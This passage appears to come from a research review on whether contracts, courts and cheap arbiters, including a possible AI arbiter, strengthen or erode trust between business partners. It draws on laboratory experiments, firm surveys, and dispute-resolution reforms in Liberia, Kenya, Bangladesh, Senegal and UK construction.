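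Wary buyers had the same opportunity but didn't use it. They offered new sellers about 13, a price at which nearly everyone delivers poor quality. Good sellers therefore looked the same as bad ones, and the buyers saw no reason to change their minds. Game theorists call this self-confirming pattern an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing course alone. Strong enforcement allows two equilibria, one with high prices and good work and the other with low prices and poor work, and people's initial beliefs determine which one they reach. Weak enforcement allows only the second, even if people start out hopeful.

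In a final set of five markets, wary buyers could see the results of every seller in the market, including those who had worked for other buyers. Quality rose to about the level that trusting buyers had achieved under strong enforcement. A seller who cheated one buyer now risked losing all seven, which gave even selfish sellers a reason to do good work. In the paper's model, if that loss is large enough, only the good equilibrium remains, so buyers no longer need to start out trusting.

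Much of what counts as "enforcement" in these experiments is not adjudication. A third party enforces only the buyer's promise to pay and never rules on a seller's quality. Introducing that enforcement did not help wary buyers and helped trusting ones only for a while. The larger gains came when buyers could remember their own sellers or see everyone's record. Long-standing partners such as the foundry and the pump maker already have that memory. The experiment can't show how much an enforceable price would add to it, because no market combined memory with prices that buyers were free to ignore.

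### Why enforcement can sour a relationship

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why people might respond badly to enforcement even when it makes them safer. One is that a contract makes good behaviour look forced. *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, 2002) found that people who had cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract instead of their partner, and their trust fell when the contract was no longer available. Non-binding contracts did less harm to trust, because people could still see a partner's good conduct as a choice.

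Control can also signal distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player decide how many points to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could first impose a small minimum. Many givers gave less when the recipient did so, and at the lowest minimums, recipients who imposed one received less on average than those who imposed none. Givers who reacted badly mostly saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

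This result has only partly held up. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). Controlled players again held back some of what they would have given freely, but usually not enough to leave the recipient worse off for using control. So the resentment appears to be real, but the original experiment probably overstated how much it hurts the recipient.

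A penalty can also change how people see breaking a rule. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them treat the extra time as a service they were paying for. A foundry that has paid an award may stop making amends for the same reason. The day-care fine was small, however, and a large enough one would presumably have made parents arrive on time.

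An arbiter would provoke some of these reactions more than others. If both firms sign a standard clause before anything goes wrong, neither has singled out the other as untrustworthy, so the clause should cause less offence than a minimum that one player imposes on another. But on-time delivery would still look just as forced, which is the problem Malhotra and Murnighan identified.

Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, measured how much people still cooperate voluntarily when a deal includes a penalty. They ran eight experiments with 500 students in Switzerland. One player, the employer, offered a wage and requested an effort between 1 and 20. The other, the worker, accepted or refused the offer and, after accepting, chose how hard to work. Each unit of effort above the first cost the worker 7 and earned the employer 35. In some phases, the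 employer could add a fine of up to 80 for falling short of the requested effort, or a bonus of up to 80 for reaching it. The maximum was enough to make an effort of 12 worthwhile, which cost the worker 77, but not 13, so any effort above 12 had to be voluntary. This arrangement resembles an arbiter that sees everything but can award only what is in escrow.

Workers gave almost nothing beyond what the incentive could enforce. When the fine or bonus was large enough to justify the requested effort, about three quarters delivered exactly that effort. Nearly a fifth gave the minimum, perhaps because they resented the terms, and hardly anyone did more than the employer asked. Incentives still raised average effort between strangers, from about 4.5 to 6.3 in one comparison. They made no significant difference between fixed partners, who averaged more than 12 in every phase. Even without incentives,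 these pairs achieved more effort through trust than the largest fine could enforce.

The experiments also repeated part of a 2002 study by Gächter and Ernst Fehr, in which workers had put in more effort when offered bonuses than when facing equivalent fines. This time, Gächter and colleagues found no consistent difference. An arbiter's designers therefore probably can't avoid crowding out just by calling a penalty a forfeited bonus.

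### After the enforcer has gone

Most business relationships include matters that no contract covers, and contracts end, so it matters whether habits formed under an enforcer carry over to dealings without one. Gächter and colleagues took pairs who had just spent ten rounds with fines or bonuses and compared them to pairs at the same stage who had never had either. Both groups now had only a wage and a request.

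| | Average effort, never had incentives | Average effort, after incentives ended |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers whose first ten rounds had incentives | 4.24 | 1.84 |
| Strangers who began with ten rounds on trust | 4.15 | 2.98 |
| Fixed partners who began with ten rounds on trust | 16.91 | 12.55 |

Strangers who had known only incentives cooperated almost as little as possible once the incentives ended. Those who had first worked on trust cooperated more, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people who have seen goodwill work are less likely to forget it when an enforcer arrives. New trading partners who use an arbiter from the start would not have that experience.

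The gap was largest among fixed partners. Pairs who had been given incentives went back to the level of effort they had made before the incentives began, while pairs who never had incentives learned to cooperate more over the same period. The incentives seem to have prevented that improvement rather than ruined the relationships. Similarly, Bolton and Katok's arbitrator made people slower to learn to settle.

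Effort was lower mainly because employers offered lower wages. Workers who still gave more than the minimum responded to a given wage much as before, though strangers who had started with incentives were also more likely to give the minimum. This fits the idea that people learn little about a partner from enforced cooperation. An employer who has mostly seen workers meet a requirement has less reason to risk a generous wage, and a worker who receives a low wage has less reason to be generous in return.

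In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) found the opposite kind of spillover. In their experiment, groups of four play two identical games side by side for twenty rounds. In each game, every member has 20 points and can put any number into a common pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the four. A point in the pool returns only half a point to its giver, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone would gain if all contributed. In some groups, one game also has a rule that anyone who contributes less than a set minimum loses all income from that game for the round.

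The rule raised contributions in the game it governed. In the other game, where people could still keep everything, contributions rose by 30 to 40 per cent as much. People were free to hold back there, and would have done so if resentment of control had been the stronger force. Engl and colleagues then removed the rule and had people play once more. Those who had played under it still contributed more, both with their old group and with strangers. They expected others to give more and were more willing to match whatever others gave.

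These results are probably compatible with those of Gächter and colleagues, because the two enforcers had different powers. In one version of the pool game, the rule required everyone to contribute everything, and the penalty was large enough to make that worthwhile. People saw their whole group cooperate and came to expect cooperation elsewhere. In the wage experiment, the penalty could secure barely more than half of the possible effort, so workers learned how much was required and did no more. If this explanation is right, an arbiter that reliably secures punctual deliveries might make the foundry and the pump maker more helpful about matters outside the contract, but one that can secure only mediocre castings might teach the foundry to make mediocre castings. But the experiments differ in other ways too. For example, an authority applied the pool game's rule to everyone in the group,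 whereas each employer in the wage experiment chose a penalty for a particular worker.

Who introduces the rule may also matter. Ho and Huffman (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Trust and the Law* and concluded that rules imposed by an experimenter or a single player tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that people adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. This favours having both sides choose the arbiter, rather than having a large customer write one into its standard terms.

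Voting was less important in the pool games. When groups chose their own minimum by unanimous agreement, the benefit to the unregulated game grew over time. But the minimum was also rising, and when the experimenters imposed the same rising minimum on other groups, the benefit grew just as much. Groups that could vote for full contributions from the start had a smaller, steady benefit. A rule that starts low and becomes stricter may increase cooperation in unregulated games more than one that requires full contributions from the start, whoever chooses it.

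An automatic safeguard can have similar effects even when it doesn't judge anyone. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a version of the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather keep going while the other swerves, but they crash if neither does. Over repeated rounds, the fairest solution is to take turns swerving.

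Christakis (2023) reports in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* that drivers who could let an automatic system swerve for them were later less likely to take turns and crashed more often when they drove without help. The system protected them from the worst result of failing to cooperate, much as a good fallback protects two firms in a dispute, but it gave them less practice at giving way.

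The original paper reports that automatic braking made people more willing to give way, although Christakis's article describes it as harmful too. A likely reason for the paper's result is that when a car brakes, the two drivers still have to work out who goes first, whereas a car that swerves decides this for them. Similarly, a program that docks the foundry's payment by itself may decide the outcome for the parties, while an arbiter that only reports why the castings were late may leave them to work it out.

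## Do firms with stronger formal contracts rely less on trust?

Several field studies find that firms with more detailed contracts or more usable courts trust their partners at least as much as other firms do, though courts seem to matter mainly between new partners. Few studies can show that the contracts caused the trust. It is harder to tell what enforcement does to firms than to people in experiments, where researchers can impose an enforcer and then remove it, because firms choose their own contracts and have to live with the courts they have.

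### Credit for strangers

A supplier that lets a customer pay after delivery trusts that customer with the price of the goods. Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002), in *Courts and Relational Contracts*, used this trade credit to measure trust. They surveyed 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, where courts worked but not very well. About two thirds of the managers thought they could use a court to enforce a contract with a trading partner.

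Suppliers that had confidence in the courts let customers pay about 5 percentage points more of the bill on credit than other suppliers did. The difference depended heavily on the supplier's relationship with the customer.

| Relationship with the customer | Extra share of the bill on credit if the supplier believes in the courts |
|---|---|
| Two months old or less | 16.6 points |
| More than a year old | 4.5 points |
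| Each side could replace the other within a week | 10.3 points |
| Each side would need more than a week | 0.6 points |
| Customer in the same city | 6.6 points |
| Customer in another city | 0.9 points |

The smaller figure in each pair could be due to chance. Suppliers seem to move quickly from relying on the courts to relying on their own experience with a customer. Customers who had bought from a supplier for three to twelve months paid a share of the bill on credit that was about 12 percentage points higher than for newer customers. The share was about 15 points higher for customers the supplier had met through other firms, family or friends than for those it had known nothing about.

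Johnson and colleagues also asked managers what they would do if an unknown firm offered to supply an input for 10 per cent less. Half would switch completely, a third would buy from both suppliers, and about a sixth would refuse. Managers who believed in the courts were more willing to try the new supplier, but no more likely to drop the old one. This slightly eases the worry that better enforcement makes old partners disposable. But a firm that adds a second supplier has a better fallback than before, even if it never meant to leave the first.

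The survey's weakness is that a trusting manager might both say that courts work and give credit to strangers. That could also explain the contrast between new and old customers, because a manager who has dealt with a customer for a year can rely on experience instead. The comparison between cities is a better test. A supplier usually has to sue in the customer's city, so courts are more useful against local customers, whereas a manager's trusting nature should affect credit to customers everywhere. The estimates fit the explanation that courts matter, but the difference between the two cities' figures could be due to chance.

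International trade shows a similar pattern. *Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2023) describes a study by Antràs and Foley of an American exporter that sold frozen chicken around the world. Importers in countries with weak contract enforcement usually had to pay in advance, but got easier terms as they built a relationship with the exporter. On this evidence, a cheap arbiter would help most with a foundry's first few orders from a customer and much less with a twelve-year partnership.

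### Detailed contracts between trusting partners

*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) draws on a survey of senior managers about how their companies bought information services. Managers with more customised contracts reported more of what Poppo and Zenger call relational governance, which includes trust, open sharing of information and a habit of working together. They also found that deals combining the two had better results.

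Todd Zenger's explanation, in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, is that the more a contract settles, the less the partners have to take on trust, and the easier they find it to trust each other about the rest. He also suggested why managers so often play contracts down, as Macaulay's businessmen did. By the time a researcher interviews them, the relationship is established and the contract no longer seems important, although it may have been vital at the start.

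Ryall and Sampson (2009), in *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, coded the terms of 52 joint development contracts in telecommunications and microelectronics. They found that a firm's contracts were more detailed, and more likely to include penalties, when it made such deals frequently. They take this as a sign that formal and informal enforcement are complements. But the pattern held whether the firm dealt with the same partner or with different ones, so it may have little to do with trust in a particular partner. A firm that signs many agreements also gets better at writing them, which could explain the added detail.

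Evidence from offshore drilling suggests the opposite. An oil company can pay a driller a fixed price for the finished well, which gives the driller a strong reason to keep costs down, or pay by the day and rely more on goodwill. As Gil and Zanarone recount, Corts and Singh (2004) studied 1,476 drilling projects and found that companies used fixed prices less often with drillers they had worked with before. Companies choose their drillers, which could distort the comparison, so Corts and Singh used the fact that rigs are expensive to move and companies tend to hire whoever is nearby.

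These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A clause that sets out who will do what may help partners who already trust each other. A fixed price is a crude incentive that makes plans harder to change, and trusting partners may do better without it.

A written contract can also change which partner has to trust the other. In Gil and Zanarone's account of film contracts in Spain, the cinema collects the ticket money, so without a written contract the distributor has to trust it to hand over a fair share. The temptation to underpay was largest for films that had already done well in America, and those films were more likely to have written terms. But under those terms the distributor sometimes owed the cinema an informal refund after the film's run, and the cinema had to trust the distributor to pay it.

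### Why the correlation can mislead

Firms that expect a long and valuable relationship may pay lawyers to write a careful contract and also spend time getting to know each other. In a survey, firms with more careful contracts would then report more trust in their partners, even if each contract slightly weakened the trust between the firms that signed it.

Suppose there are 200 partnerships, half of them important to the firms and half minor. The table gives the number in which the partners trust each other.

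| | Detailed contract | Short contract |
|---|---|---|
| Important partnerships | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Minor partnerships | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All partnerships | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Among both important and less important partnerships, trust is 10 points less common where the contract is detailed. When the two groups are combined, trust looks 20 points more common with a detailed contract, because important partnerships tend to have both trust and detailed contracts. The bias can also run the other way. If firms insist on long contracts with partners they already distrust, contracts will seem to reduce trust even though the distrust came first.

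Trust can also come before the contract and make riskier formal terms possible. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe a study by Blouin and Macchiavello of about 800 advance sales by coffee exporters in 21 countries. Some contracts fixed the price at signing, and others tied it to the world price on delivery. When the world price unexpectedly jumped, exporters with fixed prices had reason to break the contract and sell elsewhere, and more of them did. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that about half of the defaults they observed were deliberate in this way. Partners with longer relationships were more likely to agree on a fixed price, since they could better resist the temptation to default.

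### What cleaner evidence there is

The coffee study estimates that the possibility of deliberate default lowers the average exporter's output by 16 per cent, compared with perfect enforcement of every contract. One buyer said that enforcing a contract was "almost impossible" and that the firm accepted most requests to renegotiate. A cheap arbiter with the power to collect could reduce the lost output. These cases would be easy to judge because price and quantity are simple to prove.

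The reviews agree most on the basic calculation in repeated dealing, which weighs the gain from breaking a promise against the value of the relationship. Kenyan rose growers, for example, can sell to regular buyers or at a Dutch auction, where prices in the week of Valentine's Day are about 40 per cent higher than in an average week. A grower who keeps supplying a regular buyer that week gives up a measurable gain. Macchiavello and Morjaria used these forgone gains to estimate that an average relationship was worth nearly four weeks of its turnover to the two sides together. They also found that partners traded about as much in the peak week as the value of their relationship could support.

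There is also some causal evidence for the fallback effect, though it comes from competition rather than courts. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied about 200 coffee mills in Rwanda that buy from smallholder farmers, often supplying inputs or credit months before the harvest. When a rival mill is nearby, farmers can more easily take one mill's help and then break the agreement by selling to the other. Because mills may cluster where business is good for other reasons, the researchers used an engineering model of where the surrounding land suited a mill. They found that competition reduced these informal exchanges and raised the mills' costs. An extra rival even lowered the total amount of coffee farmers sold to mills and left farmers worse off.

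A better outside option can therefore damage working relationships, but it may not do so everywhere. Macchiavello and Morjaria report that trust and competition among suppliers rise together in the German car industry, although the study of that industry does not isolate cause as well. An arbiter also differs from a rival mill because it can punish a farmer who breaks an agreement, as well as make it easier for the farmer to find another buyer.

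Much less is known about courts themselves. In Johnson and colleagues' survey, belief in the courts had almost no effect between partners who would take a long time to replace each other. Gil and Zanarone suggest this may fit their prediction that better courts can help or hurt partners who would carry on under a formal contract after a breach. But the survey did not ask what partners would do after a breach, and courts may simply have been irrelevant to them.

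Gil and Zanarone propose a sharper test that uses laws restricting franchise termination. These laws make partners more likely to stay together after a breach. If the theory is right, better courts should improve performance less once such a law is in force. Researchers could compare places and industries with and without the law instead of guessing what each pair of firms would have done. More broadly, Macchiavello and Morjaria note that there is little direct causal evidence that relational contracts improve firms' performance at all, or about which institutions help firms build them.

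### Contracts that oblige firms to talk

Whether formal enforcement helps or harms may depend less on how much of a deal a contract covers than on which parts. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010), in *Braiding*, criticise earlier research for studying only how contracts make people perform, as if trust had to exist already. In a braided contract, formal terms oblige the partners to share information and consult each other, while trust governs the work itself. By exchanging information, each side can learn how capable and cooperative the other is.

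A well-known example is a 1999 research agreement between the drug company Warner-Lambert and Ligand, a smaller biotechnology firm. Nobody could predict which compounds would work, so the contract could not specify the result. Instead, it set up a committee with members from both firms, who had to agree on the research. Deadlocks went to senior executives, which gave scientists who didn't want to explain a quarrel to their superiors a reason to settle it themselves.

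Braiding largely avoids the fallback problem that Schmidt and Schnitzer described, because a duty to attend meetings and send progress reports has almost no value to partners who have stopped cooperating. The reports also make each partner harder to replace, since a new one would have to learn everything from the beginning. The foundry and the pump maker could ask an arbiter to enforce a duty to warn promptly of delays, without letting it decide what a delay should cost.

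One objection is that the idea of braiding grew out of a small number of contracts, mostly from industries where partners have to innovate together. Firms that buy standard castings may have little to discuss. Reputation can also sometimes support new and risky work without braiding. *Braided Agreements and the New Frontiers of Relational Contract Theory* (Jennejohn, 2020) contrasts modern defence negotiations, which do show braiding, with the contract for the USS Monitor, an ironclad warship of the American Civil War, whose negotiators relied on reputation. Another objection is that a partner can obey a duty to share information while sharing nothing useful.

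A cheap arbiter could make that last problem worse. If the foundry's engineers know that an arbiter may read their weekly report in a later dispute, they will be careful about admitting that a furnace needs repair. The partners could prevent this by agreeing to let the arbiter check whether a report arrived but not use its contents as evidence about performance. This would make rulings somewhat less accurate but keep the partners' conversations frank.

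Formal contracts can also help partners who don't intend to go to court. In *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic (2012) found that firms in highly innovative industries made substantial use of contracts and legal advice but relied on reputation, repeat business and shared norms to enforce their deals. They argue that the contract helps both sides agree on what counts as a breach. An arbiter could settle that question without imposing a penalty, much as the cotton trade's quality board decides whether a shipment falls short.

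### Fairness written into the contract

Frydlinger and Hart (2019), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, go further and propose writing the norms themselves into the contract. David Frydlinger is a lawyer who has advised on such agreements, and Oliver Hart is an economist at Harvard. Partners would commit to guiding principles for events the contract does not foresee. These include loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity, which means sharing resources and risks in proportion. Frydlinger and Hart also propose regular, structured meetings.

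Their running example is a health authority that pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. Family doctors then stop visiting their patients in hospital, and the group's workload rises. If the authority doesn't pay for extra staff, the group may retaliate in ways no contract can prevent, such as doing only what they must. In standard theory, the group would offer something in return for the extra staff, and both sides would gain. Frydlinger and Hart doubt this, because people resent having to give something up for what they believe they are already owed.

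In their model, each side's idea of a fair response depends on λ, the weight it puts on the other side's payoff. With one simple version of their formula, each side considers fairest whatever maximises

(1 − λ)√(own payoff) + λ√(other side's payoff),

where both payoffs are measured from that side's worst outcome. Suppose full help would cost the authority 50 and be worth 100 to the doctors. A side that gets less than it thinks fair retaliates, and costs the other side 30 per cent of the shortfall. If the authority gives the help it considers fair, the results are as follows.

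| Weight on the other side (λ) | Share of full help the authority thinks fair | Share the doctors think fair | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 95% | 64 |
| 0.4 | 47% | 82% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 17 |

The loss includes worthwhile help that was not given and the damage from retaliation. As λ rises, the authority gives more and the two sides disagree less about what it should have given.

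Frydlinger and Hart assume that written principles raise λ, so their model cannot be evidence that the principles do. Their supporting cases are successes, and firms that agree to put loyalty in a contract probably cared about the relationship beforehand. The surveys have the same problem separating cause from correlation.

The laboratory experiment in *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious that problem can be. Pairs of buyers and sellers made a non-binding agreement about a trading game that they knew would change in some unknown way. Some pairs settled on a broad principle, and others on a narrow rule that suited only the first version of the game. After the change, pairs with principles earned more. When the experimenters nudged other pairs towards stating principles, more pairs did so, and more chose the efficient quality straight after the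 change. But some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, quarrels followed, and in the long run the nudged pairs did no better. Pairs that arrived at principles by themselves may have understood each other better, which a prompt could not bring about.

### Could an arbiter apply a principle?

The quarrels in that experiment were about price, and an arbiter is well suited to set one. An AI system could apply a principle such as "share unexpected costs fairly" to a case that neither side had foreseen, before anyone felt cheated. Human judges can apply such principles too, but the partners would usually have to wait for a ruling until their relationship was over.

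In the hospital example, suppose both sides have a λ of 0.4 and an arbiter orders two thirds of the full help, the amount that people who cared equally about both sides would choose. By the same formulas, the loss falls from 37 to 24, even though each side still thinks the ruling somewhat unfair and retaliates a little. But if arguing the case made both sides care only about themselves, the loss would return to 37. It might be smaller if they blamed the arbiter, rather than each other, for a disappointing result.

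The arbiter would also need to know how much strain the extra patients cause. In Frydlinger and Hart's model, both sides can observe this strain but cannot prove it to a third party. If a ruling depended on it, the doctors would have reason to exaggerate the strain and the authority would have reason to doubt them.

Principles are also likely to become fixed rules once an arbiter applies them often. If it decides three times that loyalty requires a buyer to bear half of a rise in energy costs, every foundry will expect half. Forethought's proposed database of precedents would speed this up, and firms would welcome the predictability. But a foundry could then demand half after a good year, even from a pump maker close to bankruptcy, which would not be loyal. Cotton merchants accept strict rulings partly because their tribunals leave traders free to be flexible with each other, whereas here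 the parties have asked the arbiter to enforce flexibility.

The partners could forbid the arbiter to cite earlier cases, but its rulings would then be harder to predict, so more disputes might reach it. A more promising approach is to let it make the two sides talk but only advise on the result. It could order the authority to meet the doctors, show them its budget and give reasons for its offer. It could also tell both sides that anything from about half to four fifths of the full help would be reasonable, and let them choose the amount. The doctors would then know that the authority had chosen to meet them partway, which they could not learn from an order to pay.

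## What happened when people gained quicker or cheaper ways to settle disputes?

Governments and charities have offered some people cheaper rulings on their disputes and taught others to settle without a ruling. Training in negotiation made land disputes in Liberia less violent. Village courts in Bangladesh replaced only a small part of informal mediation, while British builders now take about 2,000 disputes a year to a fast, binding procedure. It is much less clear whether people in these disputes kept trusting and helping each other, because researchers have mostly measured violence, property, investment and the speed of courts.

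### Learning to settle without a judge

In rural Liberia, land disputes are common and often turn violent, and the state's courts are weak. The United Nations and local civil society groups ran a campaign that taught villagers to negotiate and mediate but gave nobody the power to impose a ruling. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) tested the campaign in 246 towns. The training went to 86 of them, chosen at random, and reached 15 per cent of their adults.

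A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others. Residents who had not attended the training benefited too, perhaps because trained neighbours mediated for them. But people in the trained towns punished each other outside the law more often, and there was weak evidence that they had more non-violent disagreements.

The extra disagreements could be a good sign, since a farmer who expects to talk through a boundary problem has less reason to keep quiet about it. They could also mean that people had become less willing to overlook small wrongs, an effect cheap rulings might have on the pump maker. We can't tell these explanations apart by counting disagreements. The rise in punishment is more worrying, because a community that gets better at reaching agreement may also get better at acting together against someone it dislikes.

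*Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) found that violent disputes were still much less common in the trained towns after three years. However, residents with political connections felt more secure on their land, while those with few connections felt less secure. When nobody can impose a decision, the side with more influence may still get most of what it wants, though with less violence.

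### Free help from people who know the law

A better fallback threatens the foundry's partnership with the pump maker because a firm that cheats has less to lose, and both firms suffer when trust fails. But some informal arrangements last because one side has nowhere else to go, and people with few connections might do better if they had a lawyer. If free legal help gives a widow a realistic chance of keeping her land, her brother-in-law may offer fairer terms, and if he doesn't, she loses little by ending their arrangement.

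Legal help may benefit people even before there is a ruling. In *Does Legal Representation Increase Investment?*, Aberra and Chemin (2019) studied a part of rural Kenya where land disputes were common and few people could afford a lawyer. They offered randomly chosen people a free lawyer for two years. Some cases were still unfinished at the end, but the clients' land was more secure, and they borrowed more and produced more on their farms. A neighbour with a weak claim may well give it up once he learns that the other side has a lawyer.

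Information alone can have a similar effect. Aberra and Chemin (*Know your rights!*, 2025) taught small farmers in Kenya the law that applied to their uncertain claims. Their property became more secure, and they invested more in their land. This supports the idea that an arbiter could do much of its good by telling people in advance how it would probably rule.

The main results of both Kenyan experiments concern land, credit and farming, so they don't show how relations between the neighbours changed. A man who gives up a strip of land because the other family has a lawyer may accept that he was wrong, or he may stop lending them his ox.

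### A court in the village

Bangladesh offers the closest rural test of cheap rulings. Its ordinary courts are slow and expensive, so most people take a dispute to a *shalish*, an informal hearing where local leaders try to get the two sides to agree. The state does not enforce the result. A village court also hears small cases locally, but it has the state's authority, so the losing side must comply. Each side chooses two people to sit with the head of the elected local council, and the fees are tiny.

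Researchers evaluated a programme that set these courts working, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds such studies, published the first results. *Rural Institutional Innovation* (2020) reports that the programme increased the use of village courts only to a limited extent. It did not reduce the number of cases in the district courts, which may even have risen slightly, and it had little effect on the overall cost or quality of dispute resolution.

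*Formalizing Dispute Resolution*, a later version of the study by Mattsson and Mobarak, found that village courts more than doubled the share of disputes resolved in courts backed by the state. The *shalish* still remained dominant. A hypothetical rise from 2 to 5 per cent, for example, would leave 95 per cent of disputes outside these courts. Some of the village courts' cases came from the *shalish*, so the courts partly replaced informal settlement as well as adding to it.

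The effect was probably small partly because the *shalish* was already quick, cheap and close to home. The village court's main advantage was enforcement, which matters only when the loser would otherwise refuse to comply. The pump maker's phone call to the foundry is also quick and cheap. If the foundry usually puts things right after a call, a five-dollar ruling adds little, and the two firms may keep settling their disputes by phone.

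The 2020 evaluation also found that people in places with the programme saw their communities as more harmonious. 3ie suggests that better handling of disputes may have led to less fighting between neighbours. So a local court with binding powers did not obviously harm relations in the community. But people were judging the community as a whole, and a villager who finds it calmer may still refuse to lend money to the man who took him to court.

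### Courts that move faster

Other reforms shortened the wait for a ruling without changing its price. One in Senegal required judges to finish the pre-trial stage, in which the two sides prepare their arguments and evidence, within four months, and let them reject some cases at the outset. The court of Dakar introduced the reform in its six civil and commercial chambers at different times, so researchers could compare chambers that had started with those that had not.

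Kondylis and Stein (2018), in *The Speed of Justice*, found that the reform shortened the pre-trial stage by about 43 days, with similar effects on small and large cases. In the published version, Kondylis and Stein (2021) found no effect on the quality of decisions. Using tax filings, they also found that a firm's monthly revenue fell by 8 to 11 per cent when it entered pre-trial, and by about 3 to 5 per cent more for every 100 days it stayed there. At that rate, saving 43 days would be worth roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of a firm's monthly revenue. Firms also said they would pay higher legal fees for the faster process.

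Part of that loss could come from damaged relationships, since a firm in a long lawsuit may lose the customer it is suing. It could also come from money tied up in the case or the time managers spend on it. Total revenue doesn't show how much each of these contributed, and it would recover equally well whether the two litigants resumed doing business together or each found new trading partners.

Faster courts can also attract more cases. In a nationwide experiment in Kenya, some courts received a one-page record of how often they had postponed hearings. According to *Data science for justice* (2024), a policy brief from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, this prevented 20,000 postponements and saved a total of 5,000 years of waiting, or three months per postponement. Courts became faster, and demand for them rose, especially in commercial and inheritance cases. The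 settlement model predicts this, because a shorter wait makes a ruling more attractive. Some of the new cases may be grievances that people would otherwise have had to put up with, and others may be disputes that they would have settled informally.

### Builders who can demand a decision

Britain has gone much further in one industry, construction. In the early 1990s, British builders were in recession and often fought over payment. A small firm that was owed money could wait years for a judge or an arbitrator. John Newey, a judge who specialised in construction cases, described litigation and arbitration in 1992 as "at best a misfortune and at worst a catastrophe", even for the winners. Nazzini and Kalisz (2022), in *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, trace the reform that followed. Sir Michael Latham, who led a review of the industry in 1994, recommended that an adjudicator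 should decide disputes while work was still going on. The loser would comply at once, and any further argument in court would normally wait until the building was finished.

Parliament gave both sides of most construction contracts the legal right, from May 1998, to refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. A professional body usually appoints the adjudicator, who is often a surveyor or a lawyer and has 28 days to decide. The side that brought the case can allow 14 more days, and any further extension needs both sides' consent. The decision is binding until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The right does not cover homeowners having work done on their own homes, or certain kinds of industrial work.

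People began using the law almost immediately. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) reports the number of disputes referred to adjudication, using figures from the bodies that appoint adjudicators. The table shows selected years.

| Year (May to April) | Referrals |
|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 187 |
| 1999–2000 | 1,309 |
| 2001–02 | 2,027 |
| 2010–11 | 1,064 |
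| 2020–21 | 2,171 |
| 2021–22 | 1,903 |
| 2023–24 | 2,264 |

These are the newest figures in the series. In autumn 2026, the Adjudication Society, which works with King's College London on the research, still listed the 2024 report as its latest. The set of appointing bodies changes from year to year, so small changes in the totals mean little. But referrals roughly halved over the 2000s and then more than doubled. British builders have neither simply grown dependent on adjudication nor gradually learned to do without it, as most of New York's police and firefighters seem to have done.

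It is hard to tell from the referrals whether builders quarrel more than they used to, because nobody counts the disputes that site managers settle between themselves. The total of 2,264 referrals is nearly five times the number of claims that the specialist construction court received in a recent year, but Renato Nazzini, who directs the King's research, thinks it is fairly low for such a large industry. His impression is that the threat of adjudication prevents some disputes from starting.

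The side that refers a dispute chooses when to do it, so it can prepare for months and leave its opponent only days to answer. Practitioners call a case that arrives just before the holidays a "Christmas ambush". There were only 124 referrals in December 2023, compared with 232 in both February and March 2024, and Nazzini and Godhe suggest that the unpopularity of such ambushes may be the reason. Parties may still be showing each other some courtesy, or their surveyors and lawyers may want time off at Christmas themselves.

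### What a quick decision costs

In practice, cases often take longer than the 28 days. In the 2024 survey of 166 people who work in the field, 16 per cent said a typical case ended within 28 days, 48 per cent said it took 29 to 42, and the rest said longer. That is still much faster than most lawsuits, but it isn't cheap. The median answer for the adjudicator's total fee was between £12,001 and £14,000. A fee of £13,000 is 2.6 per cent of a £500,000 claim, about 10 per cent of a £125,000 claim and 52 per cent of a £25,000 claim.

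Adjudicators most often make the loser pay their whole fee or divide it according to how well each side did. Each side also pays its own advisers, and most of the practitioners who answered the survey for King's College London's *2023 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (2023) opposed letting adjudicators make the loser cover the winner's costs. Having to pay advisers even after winning leaves small claims barely worth bringing. In the 2024 survey, only 4 per cent of respondents named claims under £25,000 as the most common kind they saw, while 42 per cent named claims between £125,001 and £500,000.

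Several appointing bodies have introduced cheaper procedures, which accounted for 425 referrals in 2023–24, almost a fifth of their total. Susan Francombe, chair of the Adjudication Society, sees these smaller cases as a significant reason for the record number of referrals. The settlement model predicts such an increase when rulings become cheaper.

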